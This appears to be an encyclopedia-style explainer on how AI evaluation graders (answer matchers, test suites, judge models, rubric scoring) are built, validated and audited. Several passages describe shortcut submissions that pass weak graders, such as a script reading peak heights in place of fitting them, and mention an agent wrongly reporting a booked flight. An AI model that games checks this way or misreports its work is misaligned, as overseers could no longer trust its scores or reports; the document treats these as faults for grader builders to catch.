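# Open-source graders for AI output: how they are built, validated and audited

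## What a grader is and what makes one open

In AI evaluation, a grader is a program or model that turns an AI system's output into a verdict or a number. Developers and outside testers run a system on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and the grader grades its output on each task. Most published AI scores are counts or averages of these grades. Some graders are a few lines of code that compare an answer with an answer key. Others pass the answer to a second language model with instructions for marking it.

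An open-source grader is one whose code anyone may read, run and change. Its verdicts depend on more than code, though, so a grader can be open in some respects and closed in others.

### From 100 answers to "72%"

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 72% on a benchmark of 100 questions. The model wrote a response to each question, a script extracted the final answer from each response, and the grader accepted 72 of the answers. The script then divided 72 by 100.

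The grader needed a standard of correctness to do this. For an arithmetic question, the standard is a reference answer, which the grader treats as correct. For a programming task, it is usually a set of tests that run the model's code and check what it does. An essay or a research report has no single right version, so the benchmark's makers write a rubric, which is a set of criteria, often with points attached. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI bodies, defines "rubric" more narrowly, as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, that domain experts help develop.

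Ordinary code cannot check whether an essay "explains the risks clearly". That kind of rubric needs either a person or a judge model, which is a language model asked to grade another model's output (also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder"). The judge model needs a prompt describing what to look for and how to report its verdict. It also has settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its output is.

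The last component is a rule for combining verdicts. One task may have several graders, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual options as requiring every grader to pass the output, requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mixing the two. A judge model may also score the same answer several times. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes a sample write-up in which the judge scores each answer five times and the median is the final score.

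The system under test may also get several attempts at each task, and the rule for combining the results can greatly change the score. If a system succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three independent attempts, its average score is 75%. The chance that all three attempts succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The grader's verdicts are the same in each case. A reader who sees only "72%" cannot tell which of these quantities it estimates.

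### Code-based graders and judge models

Code-based graders run tests, compare an answer with a key, or inspect the state that an agent left behind. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps, and its account of what it did may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end a session by telling the customer "Your flight has been booked", while a code-based grader checks the airline's database for the reservation. These graders are fast and cheap, and they give the same verdict every time if the software around them stays the same. But they can reject a valid answer if the programmer did not expect its form.

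Judge models handle varied output better than code does, because they can read free-form text and apply criteria that nobody knows how to program. But they cost more to run, and the same judge can give the same output different marks.

*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) describes a fairly typical grader, which marks whole projects out of 45 points using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The judge receives one rubric category at a time, with the possible scores, a description of each score and the relevant project files. Its instructions are to apply publication-level standards, disregard jargon and wordiness, and give the lower mark when unsure between two. The researchers graded each project ten times to measure how much the marks varied, and found an average standard deviation of 1.2 points.

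Many evaluations combine both families. Anthropic sketches such a grader for a task in which an agent must fix a login system that lets people in without a password. Tests check that the system now refuses empty passwords, another check confirms that the security log recorded the blocked attempt, and a judge model rates the quality of the code against a rubric. The sketch deliberately includes more components than most coding evaluations need; they usually combine unit tests with one rubric.

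All of these examples score one output at a time. A judge model can also pick the better of two outputs, which is called pairwise comparison. The result is a win rate, which depends on the opponent as well as the system, so a system with a 72% win rate would score lower against a stronger opponent. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out that pairwise comparison is of limited use when there is no second response to compare, or when the evaluator needs to know how good a response is on a finer scale. They therefore studied single-output scoring, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5.

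### False passes and false fails

A grader that returns pass or fail can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a bad output, which is a false pass, or reject a good one, which is a false fail. Imagine that careful experts recheck all 100 answers behind the 72% and find that 70 of them are good:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Output is good** | 65 correct passes | 5 false fails | 70 |
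| **Output is bad** | 7 false passes | 23 correct fails | 30 |
| **Total** | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The false pass rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts, here 7 out of 30, or 23%. The false fail rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, 5 out of 70, or 7%. The two rates have different denominators, so they do not add up to an overall error rate.

The published 72% is close to the true 70% because the errors nearly cancel out. A much worse grader that rejected 25 of the good answers and accepted 27 of the bad ones would also pass 72.

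Research papers often summarise the same four cells with other measures. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two common approaches, both of which treat human verdicts as correct. One reports agreement, the share of outputs on which grader and human give the same verdict, which is 88% in the table. The other reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good (65 of 72, or 90%), and recall is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts (65 of 70, or 93%). Recall is one minus the false fail rate, but precision can't be calculated from the false pass rate alone, because it also depends on how many of the outputs are good.

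Sorting outputs into the two rows of the table requires human labels, which are people's verdicts on a sample of outputs, and those people need a standard too. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked how language-technology papers report their human evaluations and found that only around half included the guidelines given to the evaluators.

Sometimes the standard itself is in dispute. During a flight-booking task on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark marked its solution as a fail, although Anthropic considers it better for the customer than the expected one. This was a false fail if the task was to help the customer, but not if it was to apply the policy as its writers meant it.

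### Why graders replaced human marking, and how

The main reason to automate grading is cost. Writing questions and reference answers is typically a one-time expense, as Anthropic's *Empirical performance evaluations* explains, but grading must be paid for each time an evaluation is run, and developers rerun evaluations often. Dev and colleagues estimated that their best method cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert human graders in time and money, and in several cases it was at least as accurate. Their human comparison was a small pilot, and they still regard expert graders as the gold standard. Automation also lets an evaluator apply one procedure to many models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency, describes such evaluations as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise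 or resources. However, NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

Automatic scoring of text is much older than judge models. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and became the standard metric for machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in an output also appear in a reference translation. ROUGE followed in 2004 and does something similar for summaries, with more weight on how much of the reference the output covers. Both take little compute and give repeatable scores, but they miss paraphrases. For example, the output "management reduced spending" shares no words with the reference "the firm cut its costs". *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) notes that such metrics often correlate weakly with human judgement on complex or creative tasks, and attributes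 the move to judge models to this weakness and the expense of human evaluation.

That move began in earnest in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compared the preferences of judge models with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. It reported that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Later evidence is less uniform. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 70 papers that compared judge models with people. The correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower for narrower criteria such as fluency and coherence.

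Researchers adopted judge models quickly. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of these papers used a judge model. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Older metrics stayed in use, and over the whole period 81.5% of machine-translation papers reported BLEU. Yang's team used language models to classify the papers. In a sample of 110 papers, the classification matched human readers about 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge model.

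Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers on generating longer texts that included human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 (446 of 731) to 43% in 2025 (872 of 2,018), although the number that included it almost doubled. Yang's team found that papers with a judge model were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, after adjusting for year, venue and type of task. This may be partly because people are now also needed to check the judge.

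These figures describe research on open-ended text, where judge models are most useful. Benchmarks as a whole use a different mix of grading methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching against a correct answer, 17.1% used judge models and 13.0% used human ratings; some used more than one method. The review stops in 2024, so it probably understates current use of judge models.

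### The parts that can be open or closed

A grader has several parts, and its makers can publish or withhold most of them separately:

| Part | What it contains | What "closed" usually means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The program that collects outputs, runs tests or calls the judge, and computes the score | Outsiders see only a description of the procedure |
| Prompt | The exact text that the judge model receives | Outsiders see a summary or a redacted example |
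| Rubric | The criteria, with any points or weights | Outsiders know the topics but not the criteria |
| Reference answers or tests | The standard for each task | The makers keep some or all of them private |
| Judge weights | The parameters of the judge model | Users can reach the model only through its owner's service |
| Grading records | The stored outputs, verdicts, prompts, settings and versions behind a score | The public sees only totals or averages |

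Code-based graders have no judge prompt or judge weights, so the list is shorter for them. When a grader uses a judge model, "open" means that the model is open-weight, with parameters anyone can download, keep and rerun.

Grading records are easy to overlook because they exist only once someone runs the grader. Two laboratories can use the same public grader and hold different records. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep logs of the model doing the tasks and separate logs of the judge marking its work. It also advises them to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the code, and the settings for prompts and scoring. These records are open only if someone also decides to release them.

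A developer can also describe parts of a grader without releasing them. For full credit, *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a developer's report to name the judge model and any modifications to it, show an example prompt (redactions are allowed), and say whether the final scores combine more than one marking by the judge and, if so, how. A developer could meet all of these requirements and still keep the code, the full rubric and the judge's weights private.

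Often the code is public but the judge model is not. Dev and colleagues published the code for reproducing their results on GitHub, but the methods they tested ran on closed-weight models. Anyone can read how the code builds a prompt and records a mark. To reproduce the marks, though, they have to send each response to a model on a company's servers, and they cannot keep a copy of that model.

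## Graders that run tests or compare answers

A code-based grader gives the same verdict each time it grades the same answer, even when that verdict is wrong. If it cannot parse the format a model usually uses for its answers, that model can lose much of its score.

### Comparing an answer with a key

Answer matching suits questions with one short correct answer, such as most problems on mathematics benchmarks. *Math Verify*, the documentation of an open-source checker from Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models and datasets), describes how the checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form, and compares it with the reference answer. An error at any of these steps can cause the checker to mark a correct answer wrong.

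Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX typesetting code for one half, and a model ends its response with `\boxed{0.5}`, which draws a box around 0.5. If the extraction step searches only for a line starting with "Answer:", it finds nothing and the response is marked wrong. A better extraction step also searches for boxes and retrieves 0.5. The grader then applies fixed formatting rules, such as deleting dollar signs or rewriting `\dfrac` (a larger-print fraction) as `\frac`. None of these rules turns 0.5 into `\frac{1}{2}`, so if the grader then compares the two character by character, it still marks the correct response wrong.

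Math-Verify avoids this by comparing values. It converts both answers into expressions in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and tests whether they are equal. It therefore accepts 0.5 for one half, 2√2 for √8, and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)². *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), which lists these cases, also measured how much each step matters. It applied three matchers to the same responses from two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with eight responses to each problem:

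| Matcher | Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds "Answer:" lines, compares text | 18.55% | 35.05% | 5.00% |
| Also finds boxes, compares text | 78.15% | 71.73% | 73.33% |
| Math-Verify: finds boxes, compares values | 96.35% | 94.53% | 75.83% |

The prompt specified a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had been trained to box its answers and often wrote only the box. For the smaller model on MATH-500, searching for boxes added 59.6 points, and comparing values added another 18.2. On AIME 2024, comparing values added only 2.5 points, probably because the competition's answers are all whole numbers, which can be written in few ways.

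The same problem had already distorted the rankings on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which is now retired. The leaderboard included 1,324 hard mathematics problems and required each response to end with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." A model that boxed its answer but left out this wording got no credit. The old parser also reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to "0", could not read "100%", and did not treat 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal.

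Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company replaced the parser and re-scored all 3,751 models, they gained an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The gains were very uneven. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. Because the old parser's errors had mainly lowered the scores of models with particular writing habits, fixing them also changed the rankings. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially, and many models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard, although its first four places stayed the same.

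Math-Verify also misses some correct answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* compared Qwen3-8B before and after extra training meant to shorten its reasoning. The trained model often ended with a plain "Answer:" line and no box, as the prompt asked. Math-Verify's default settings recognise such a line only when the answer is a number or arithmetic expression, so they missed names such as "Evelyn", multiple-choice letters and some fractions without LaTeX markers. On MATH-500, the model's score fell after training from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify, but rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest matcher. A second search for "Answer:" lines recovered 129 of the trained model's 4,000 responses, which removed most of the apparent loss.

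Comparing values can also make a grader too lenient. If a problem says "simplify √8", a matcher that tests only for equality would accept the response "√8" because it equals the reference answer, 2√2. Math-Verify's developers anticipated some such abuses. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify by huggingface*, a third-party summary, certain comparisons, such as those between inequalities and intervals, are deliberately asymmetric, so swapping the response and the reference answer can change the verdict.

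### Running tests on an agent's code

Programming tasks rarely have one correct answer to match, because many different programs can do the same job. The grader runs the code instead. SWE-bench, which became the standard benchmark of this type, takes its tasks from problems that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how it works. The agent receives the users' description of the problem (the "issue") and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code, and the grader then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees:

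- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check whether the agent solved the problem.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check whether the agent broke something else.

The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. An agent that changes nothing fails the first group, and one that removes a bug by deleting the whole feature should fail the second, if some test covers that feature. Tests never cover everything, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that code can pass them all and still introduce bugs.

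The tests can also be too strict. In SWE-bench, they come from the same pull request (a package of proposed changes) as the developers' fix. The developers wrote them to check their own code, not other correct solutions, so the tests can require details that the developers could have chosen differently, such as a function's name or the wording of a message.

OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that one function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. A programmer might reasonably make the setting work. The developers instead decided to retire it, and their test requires a warning in their exact words, including the version in which support for the setting will end. The agent cannot read the discussion in which they chose those words. OpenAI later had software developers screen the tasks for faults like this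 and released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed.

Tests that rely on private names cause similar failures. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, in which the original developer had reorganised an internal helper function. An agent solved the task by writing the same logic directly where the program needed it, but failed the tests because they tried to import code that existed only in the developer's version.

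### Testing behaviour instead of one person's code

One remedy is to write new tests for the behaviour the task describes. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a benchmark released in May 2026, does this for 113 tasks in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by copying a known fix. The hidden tests check the program's visible behaviour, and Datacurve's stated rule is that any solution that behaves correctly passes, whatever its internal names or structure.

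Writing tests forces the builder to decide what the task requires. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret differently how an AI system should handle unusual cases, and that a set of evaluations settles the question. The agent needs to know these decisions too, because a sensible solution can fail if the builder settles an ambiguity in the tests but not in the instructions.

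DeepSWE's grader also controls which parts of the agent's work it examines. Like the check for a flight reservation in an airline's database, it is a state check, which inspects what the agent left behind. But an agent can change many things while it works. It may install software, leave temporary files or alter a configuration, and any of these could affect the tests. Since version 1.1, grading has therefore taken place in a separate container, which is an isolated software environment:

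1. The agent works in its own container and commits its changes, which means saving them in the project's version history.
2. A script extracts the committed changes as a patch, a file listing the lines that the agent added and removed.
3. The grader applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a second container.
4. The hidden tests run there, and the grader stores the verdict, the fraction of tests that passed, the failure messages and the raw logs.

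The reference solution plays no part in these steps. Datacurve includes it so that reviewers can check the task.

A state check also needs a rule for agents that never finish. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, Epoch AI explains, an agent that runs out of time fails, while errors by the model's provider or the testing infrastructure do not count. Because timeouts count as failures, speed can have a large effect on scores. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide, cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the auditors kept the same OpenAI model but changed the software that turns its responses into actions, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when they allowed more time per task, so they attributed it more to time limits than to ability.

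Another remedy is to adapt the existing tests to each solution. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition in which a language model edits the tests, or the code around them, to match the names and wording that the agent chose. The edited tests then run as ordinary code. This lets one test suite accept many designs, but the grader now depends partly on a model, and a bad edit could change the verdict.

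FrontierCode also grades the tests that the agent wrote. It runs them on the unfixed code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug.

### Testing the grader with control submissions

A builder can find many of these faults before any model attempts the benchmark, by grading control submissions, whose quality is known in advance. Four kinds are especially useful:

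| Control submission | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference solution | Pass | The solution, tests or environment is broken |
| Empty or unchanged submission | Fail | The grader gives credit for no work |
| Shortcut that skips the real work | Fail | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Valid solution with a different design | Pass | The grader demands one implementation |

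SWE-bench has the first two controls built in, because its fail-to-pass tests must fail on the unchanged code and pass on the developers' fix. The scikit-learn task satisfies both but is still unfair. Its reference solution contains the exact warning that the test checks for, so only a valid solution by someone else would expose the fault.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, applies similar controls to each test separately. An agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Another agent wrote the tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised version of the benchmark, explains that the original builders kept a test only if it passed on the real program and failed on a dummy one. The dummy check removes tests that any program would pass.

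At Cognition, Lu and colleagues require the writer of each FrontierCode task to play a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to earn a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The task writer then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. Since FrontierCode also awards partial scores, the task writer must produce four more solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check that the grader can distinguish them. Cognition's own coding agent, Devin, searches for further loopholes.

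If a builder publishes the tests and reference solutions, outsiders can run the simplest control, which is to check that the reference solutions pass. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this within days of that benchmark's release, for less than a dollar of computing. In the first run, all 113 reference solutions failed because the rented machine lacked software that the grader needed, so no task reached its tests. After Kim installed it, 109 passed and four failed, and the four failed again when run alone. Kim could not establish whether the cause was a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in the software environment since Datacurve built the benchmark. Until the cause is known, a model's failure on one of those four tasks is hard to interpret.

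### A worked example: fitting peaks in a spectrum

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), the Hugging Face guide that the Korean summary covers, shows how to build a small benchmark from start to finish. In its example, a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A Raman spectrum records how a material scatters laser light. Graphene's spectrum has distinctive peaks, including two called D and G, and a higher ratio of D to G means more defects in the sheet, according to *raman mapper*, a page from a graphene researcher.

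The laboratory wants the agent to fit the peaks, which means finding the curve that best matches each one. The obvious grader would compare the D-to-G ratio in the agent's results with the expected value. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* recommends testing an evaluation before running any models on it, and describes a test using a shortcut script that read the height of each peak directly from the data and fitted nothing. The script matched the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks.

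The authors then added a check on the fitted values for each peak, which blocked the shortcut. The reference solution could not have revealed this weakness, because it passes with or without the check. The shortcut probably worked so well because the spectra were synthetic. In real measurements, noise and overlapping peaks could make a height read directly from the data a poor substitute for a fitted one.

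With the stricter grader in place, each model attempted every task three times. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 attempts. In 11 of those failures it produced no results file, and in the other two the fit was wrong. When it did produce a file, the file was correct 11 times out of 13, so a builder who saw only the failure total might wrongly conclude that the model was bad at fitting peaks. The score did not distinguish missing files from wrong fits. The authors found the difference by reading the traces, which are full records of the model's messages, commands and their results. They published the tasks and the records of the runs, so others can check the diagnosis.

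## Graders that ask a language model to judge

When code cannot check an output, a judge model grades it against written criteria. A script combines the output and the grading instructions into a prompt for the judge model. A parser then extracts the verdict from the reply, and ordinary code turns the verdicts into a score. The builder has choices at every step, and some that look minor change the score.

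### What goes into the prompt

Some judges get little context. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, models write long reports on problems in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The judge gets the report and one criterion, and replies "Yes" or "No". The researchers left out the original task because they thought the extra text might confuse the judge, and because experts had written each criterion to make sense alone. For example, one criterion for a finance memo is whether it states that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating. A judge can check that without knowing what else the client wanted.

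Other judges need much more material. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric, the requirement and the agent's files. The files are often too long for one prompt, so the judge ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten. It reads the source code to check whether the agent wrote a method correctly. To check whether a result matches the paper, it reads the logs and output files from a fresh run of the code, but not the source code, so plausible code cannot earn credit for a missing result.

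A length limit can also affect the score. In *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026), the grader for a set of financial questions cuts every answer off at 12,000 characters, so anything correct after that point earns no credit.

The prompt also contains instructions for borderline cases, where two judges could otherwise reasonably disagree. In the rubric for HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, a response can count as harmful even if it includes warnings, and harmful code can count even if it has errors.

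How much freedom a judge should have seems to depend on the model. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) gave judges a marking scheme for each proof and varied the instructions for using it. OpenAI's o3 was most accurate when it could give credit for valid alternative approaches. The weaker o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when told to follow the scheme strictly, which made them less likely to give too many points.

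### Where the criteria come from

Good criteria take a long time to write. For ProfBench, experts wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task and spent 10 to 20 hours in total on each task. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Each PaperBench rubric covers one paper and took several weeks to write, with help from one of that paper's authors.

Criteria written by experts can still be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, checks the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical conversations, against clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria about clinical matters, 881 had support in a guideline, 67 concerned points that the guideline did not cover, and 28 contradicted it. In the other nine cases, the guideline noted a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus. A language model made most of these comparisons, and the researchers allowed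 for an error rate of up to 3% after manual checks. Unless the criteria's writers had good reasons to depart from the guidelines, a judge that perfectly applied the 28 criteria that contradict them would reward the wrong advice.

### From the judge's reply to a verdict

The output format determines whether the judge or the code weighs the criteria. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), one prompt lists the criteria without weights and requires a single whole number from 1 to 5. The judge decides how much each criterion matters, and nobody can recover its reasoning from the number. The financial grader with the 12,000-character limit instead requires a true or false verdict for each rubric item, and code calculates the fraction passed.

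Asking the judge for all its verdicts in one call saves money, but the judge can skip an item or return an extra verdict. The financial grader's parser therefore accepts a reply only if it contains exactly one verdict per item. ProfBench avoids the problem by making a separate call for each criterion. To keep this affordable, it allows only one token (a word or part of a word) of output from judges that do not reason before answering.

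The builder also has to decide how to handle replies that the parser cannot read. Suppose a judge passes 72 of 100 outputs, fails 24, and gives unreadable replies for the other four. The score is 72% if unreadable replies count as fails, and 75% if the script drops them. A third option is to ask the judge again.

### Scoring with rubric points

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe things a good answer should do, and negative criteria describe mistakes. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The score for one conversation is:

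score = points from all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby, and a model's answer gets these verdicts:

| Invented criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the parent to get medical care urgently | +8 | Yes | +8 |
| Asks about warning signs such as trouble breathing | +7 | No | 0 |
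| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Suggests a medicine without advising the parent to ask a doctor | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The answer earns 7 of 20 available points, or 35%. Without the mistake it would have earned 13 of 20, or 65%. The denominator excludes the −6, so an answer that does everything right and makes no mistakes gets 100%.

A score can also be negative. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor asking about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the answer never says to call for help. The medical assistant being tested mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help,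 so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 of 25 points, or −12%. If it had started by telling the doctor to call for help, it would have scored 17 of 25, or 68%. The difference is 80 percentage points because two criteria cover the call for help.

HealthBench does not report negative totals, so the grader must at some point clip scores, raising any below zero to zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages the scores across conversations and then clips only the average. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order for HealthBench Professional, which also adjusts each score for response length. But the pseudocode from Ravichandran's team clips each response's score before averaging. For the two answers above, the official order gives (35 − 12) ÷ 2 = 11.5%, and clipping first gives (35 + 0) ÷ 2 = 17.5%.

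Clipping each response's score can raise the average but not lower it. In the company's headline comparison, its assistant scores 0.68 on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations and GPT-5 scores 0.46, a figure taken from published results. If the company's code works like its pseudocode, some of the gap may come from the clipping.

### Weighting criteria in a tree

PaperBench has 8,316 requirements across 20 papers, too many for a convenient flat list, so it arranges each paper's requirements as a tree. The top node is the replication of the whole paper, its branches are the main contributions, and each branch divides further until it reaches requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails only these final requirements. Every other node's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

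Suppose a paper has two main contributions with weights of 3 and 1. The agent meets one of two equally weighted requirements for the first contribution, scoring 50%, and all the requirements for the second, scoring 100%. Its score for the paper is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) ÷ 4 = 62.5%. A requirement's effect on the final score therefore depends on the weights of all the branches above it.

Grading one submission this way with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66 in 2025, while a human expert needed tens of hours. A cheaper version, which checks only whether the code looks right without running it, cost about $10, but its scores correlated only weakly with the full benchmark's.

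Complex ways of combining verdicts may add little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several methods using the same verdicts on the same criteria, and neither a tree nor a special weighting scheme consistently improved on a flat weighted list. The content of the criteria mattered more. A tree may still help rubric writers, because it forces them to break vague goals into things that someone can check.

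### Scoring one answer against another

In a pairwise comparison, the judge can simply name the better answer, but it can also score both answers and let code calculate a preference. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, an open-source framework that runs several pairwise benchmarks, use the second method. Their judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and this formula converts the two scores into a probability that B beats A:

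P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(sB − sA)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of answers A and B. If A gets 6 and B gets 9, the exponent is −0.9 and the probability that B wins is 1 / (1 + 0.407), or about 0.71. Equal scores give 0.5. Each extra point in B's favour multiplies the odds that B wins by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Even if B gets 10 and A gets 0, the probability is only about 0.95.

The formula gives B 0.71 for scores of 6 and 9 but only 0.57 for scores of 8 and 9, whereas a grader that counted winners would record a full win for B in both cases. These values depend on the 0.3, which sets how sharply the probability responds to the difference in scores. With 1 in its place, scores of 6 and 9 would give 0.95. The 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that people would prefer B 71% of the time, unless someone has checked that against human choices.

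JudgeArena can also run each comparison twice with the order of the answers reversed, because a judge may favour an answer for its position. If the second run scored A at 7 and B at 8, the two probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.57, averaging 0.64. The framework keeps both results, so users can later see any disagreement. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with the original benchmarks' leaderboards. The questions are the same, but their judge gives two numbers, whereas the original judges gave a verdict.

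### RAND's comparison of five designs

With so many choices, a builder might expect a more elaborate grader to be more accurate. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested this in a study published in April 2026. They compared five ways to build a rubric grader:

- A single rubric puts the instructions, the scoring scale and the answer in one prompt, and the judge returns one score.
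- Metaprompting has a language model rewrite the rubric first, adding an expert persona, detailed decision rules and examples.
- The list-of-items method makes a separate call for each item, gets a 0 or 1, and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split a general rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm then finds the weights that best fit a set of practice examples.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the wording that gives the lowest error on practice examples.

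The four benchmarks were school essays, responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers to specialised biology questions (BioTAQ), and logs of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA). Human experts had scored all of them. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, and normalised it so that benchmarks with different scales could be compared. An error of 0.10 is roughly a tenth of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

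| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Baseline grader | 0.286 | 0.346 | none | 0.129 |

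The study's main finding is that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points against baseline graders. This reduction mostly measures the benefit of a better judge model, since Dev and colleagues gave the baseline models the same rubric, with some changes to the format. It was 9 points on the DNA-order benchmark, where the baseline was the small model GPT-4.1 nano, and 21 to 25 points on the harmful-request benchmark, where the baseline was Prometheus, an older open-weight model trained for grading.

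Comparing the rows in each column shows how design affects error. For GPT-4.1, decomposition more than doubled the error on harmful requests and made almost no difference on essays. The list of items was worse on both benchmarks where the team tried it. Among smaller judges, though, the list beat the single rubric on the biology questions for both mini models and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev's team suggests that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

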